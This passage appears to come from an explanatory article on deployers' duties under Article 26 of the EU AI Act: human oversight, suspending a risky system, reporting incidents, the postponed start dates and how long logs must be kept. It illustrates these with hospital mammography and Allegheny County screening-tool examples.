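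A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

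The duty covers risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a fall in output would not trigger it, and nor would the bank's miscount of calls. But where people could come to harm, the provision makes no exception for a learning period. The duty applies as soon as the deployer has reason to think that there may be a risk, even without proof that the system is faulty. A hospital that suspected its AI was causing doctors to miss cancers could not lawfully keep using it for three months to see whether the doctors adapted.

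The duty to suspend concerns use "in accordance with the instructions", which leaves a gap. If staff cause the danger by ignoring the instructions, the deployer is breaking a different rule, which requires it to make sure staff follow them. It would then have to correct the staff, but it is less clear that it would have to stop using the system. The recurring question in these cases, whether the fault lies in the software or in how people use it, will therefore also have legal consequences. The Commission has yet to settle such points, but the amended Act requires it to write guidelines on applying Article 26.

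None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

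Many systems now in use may stay outside the rules for longer. If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. It could be hard to tell when a series of small updates adds up to a significant change. Vara, for example, updated its mammography models three times during the German study. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

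Even when the duty to suspend applies, it will depend on someone noticing the problem. In Allegheny County, hotline staff went against many of the wrong scores for two and a half years without anyone concluding that the tool was broken. A deployer in that position would have had no clear reason to suspend it. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs, but the general minimum is six months. An agency that kept its logs for only six months and discovered such a fault after two and a half years would have lost the records of the first two years.
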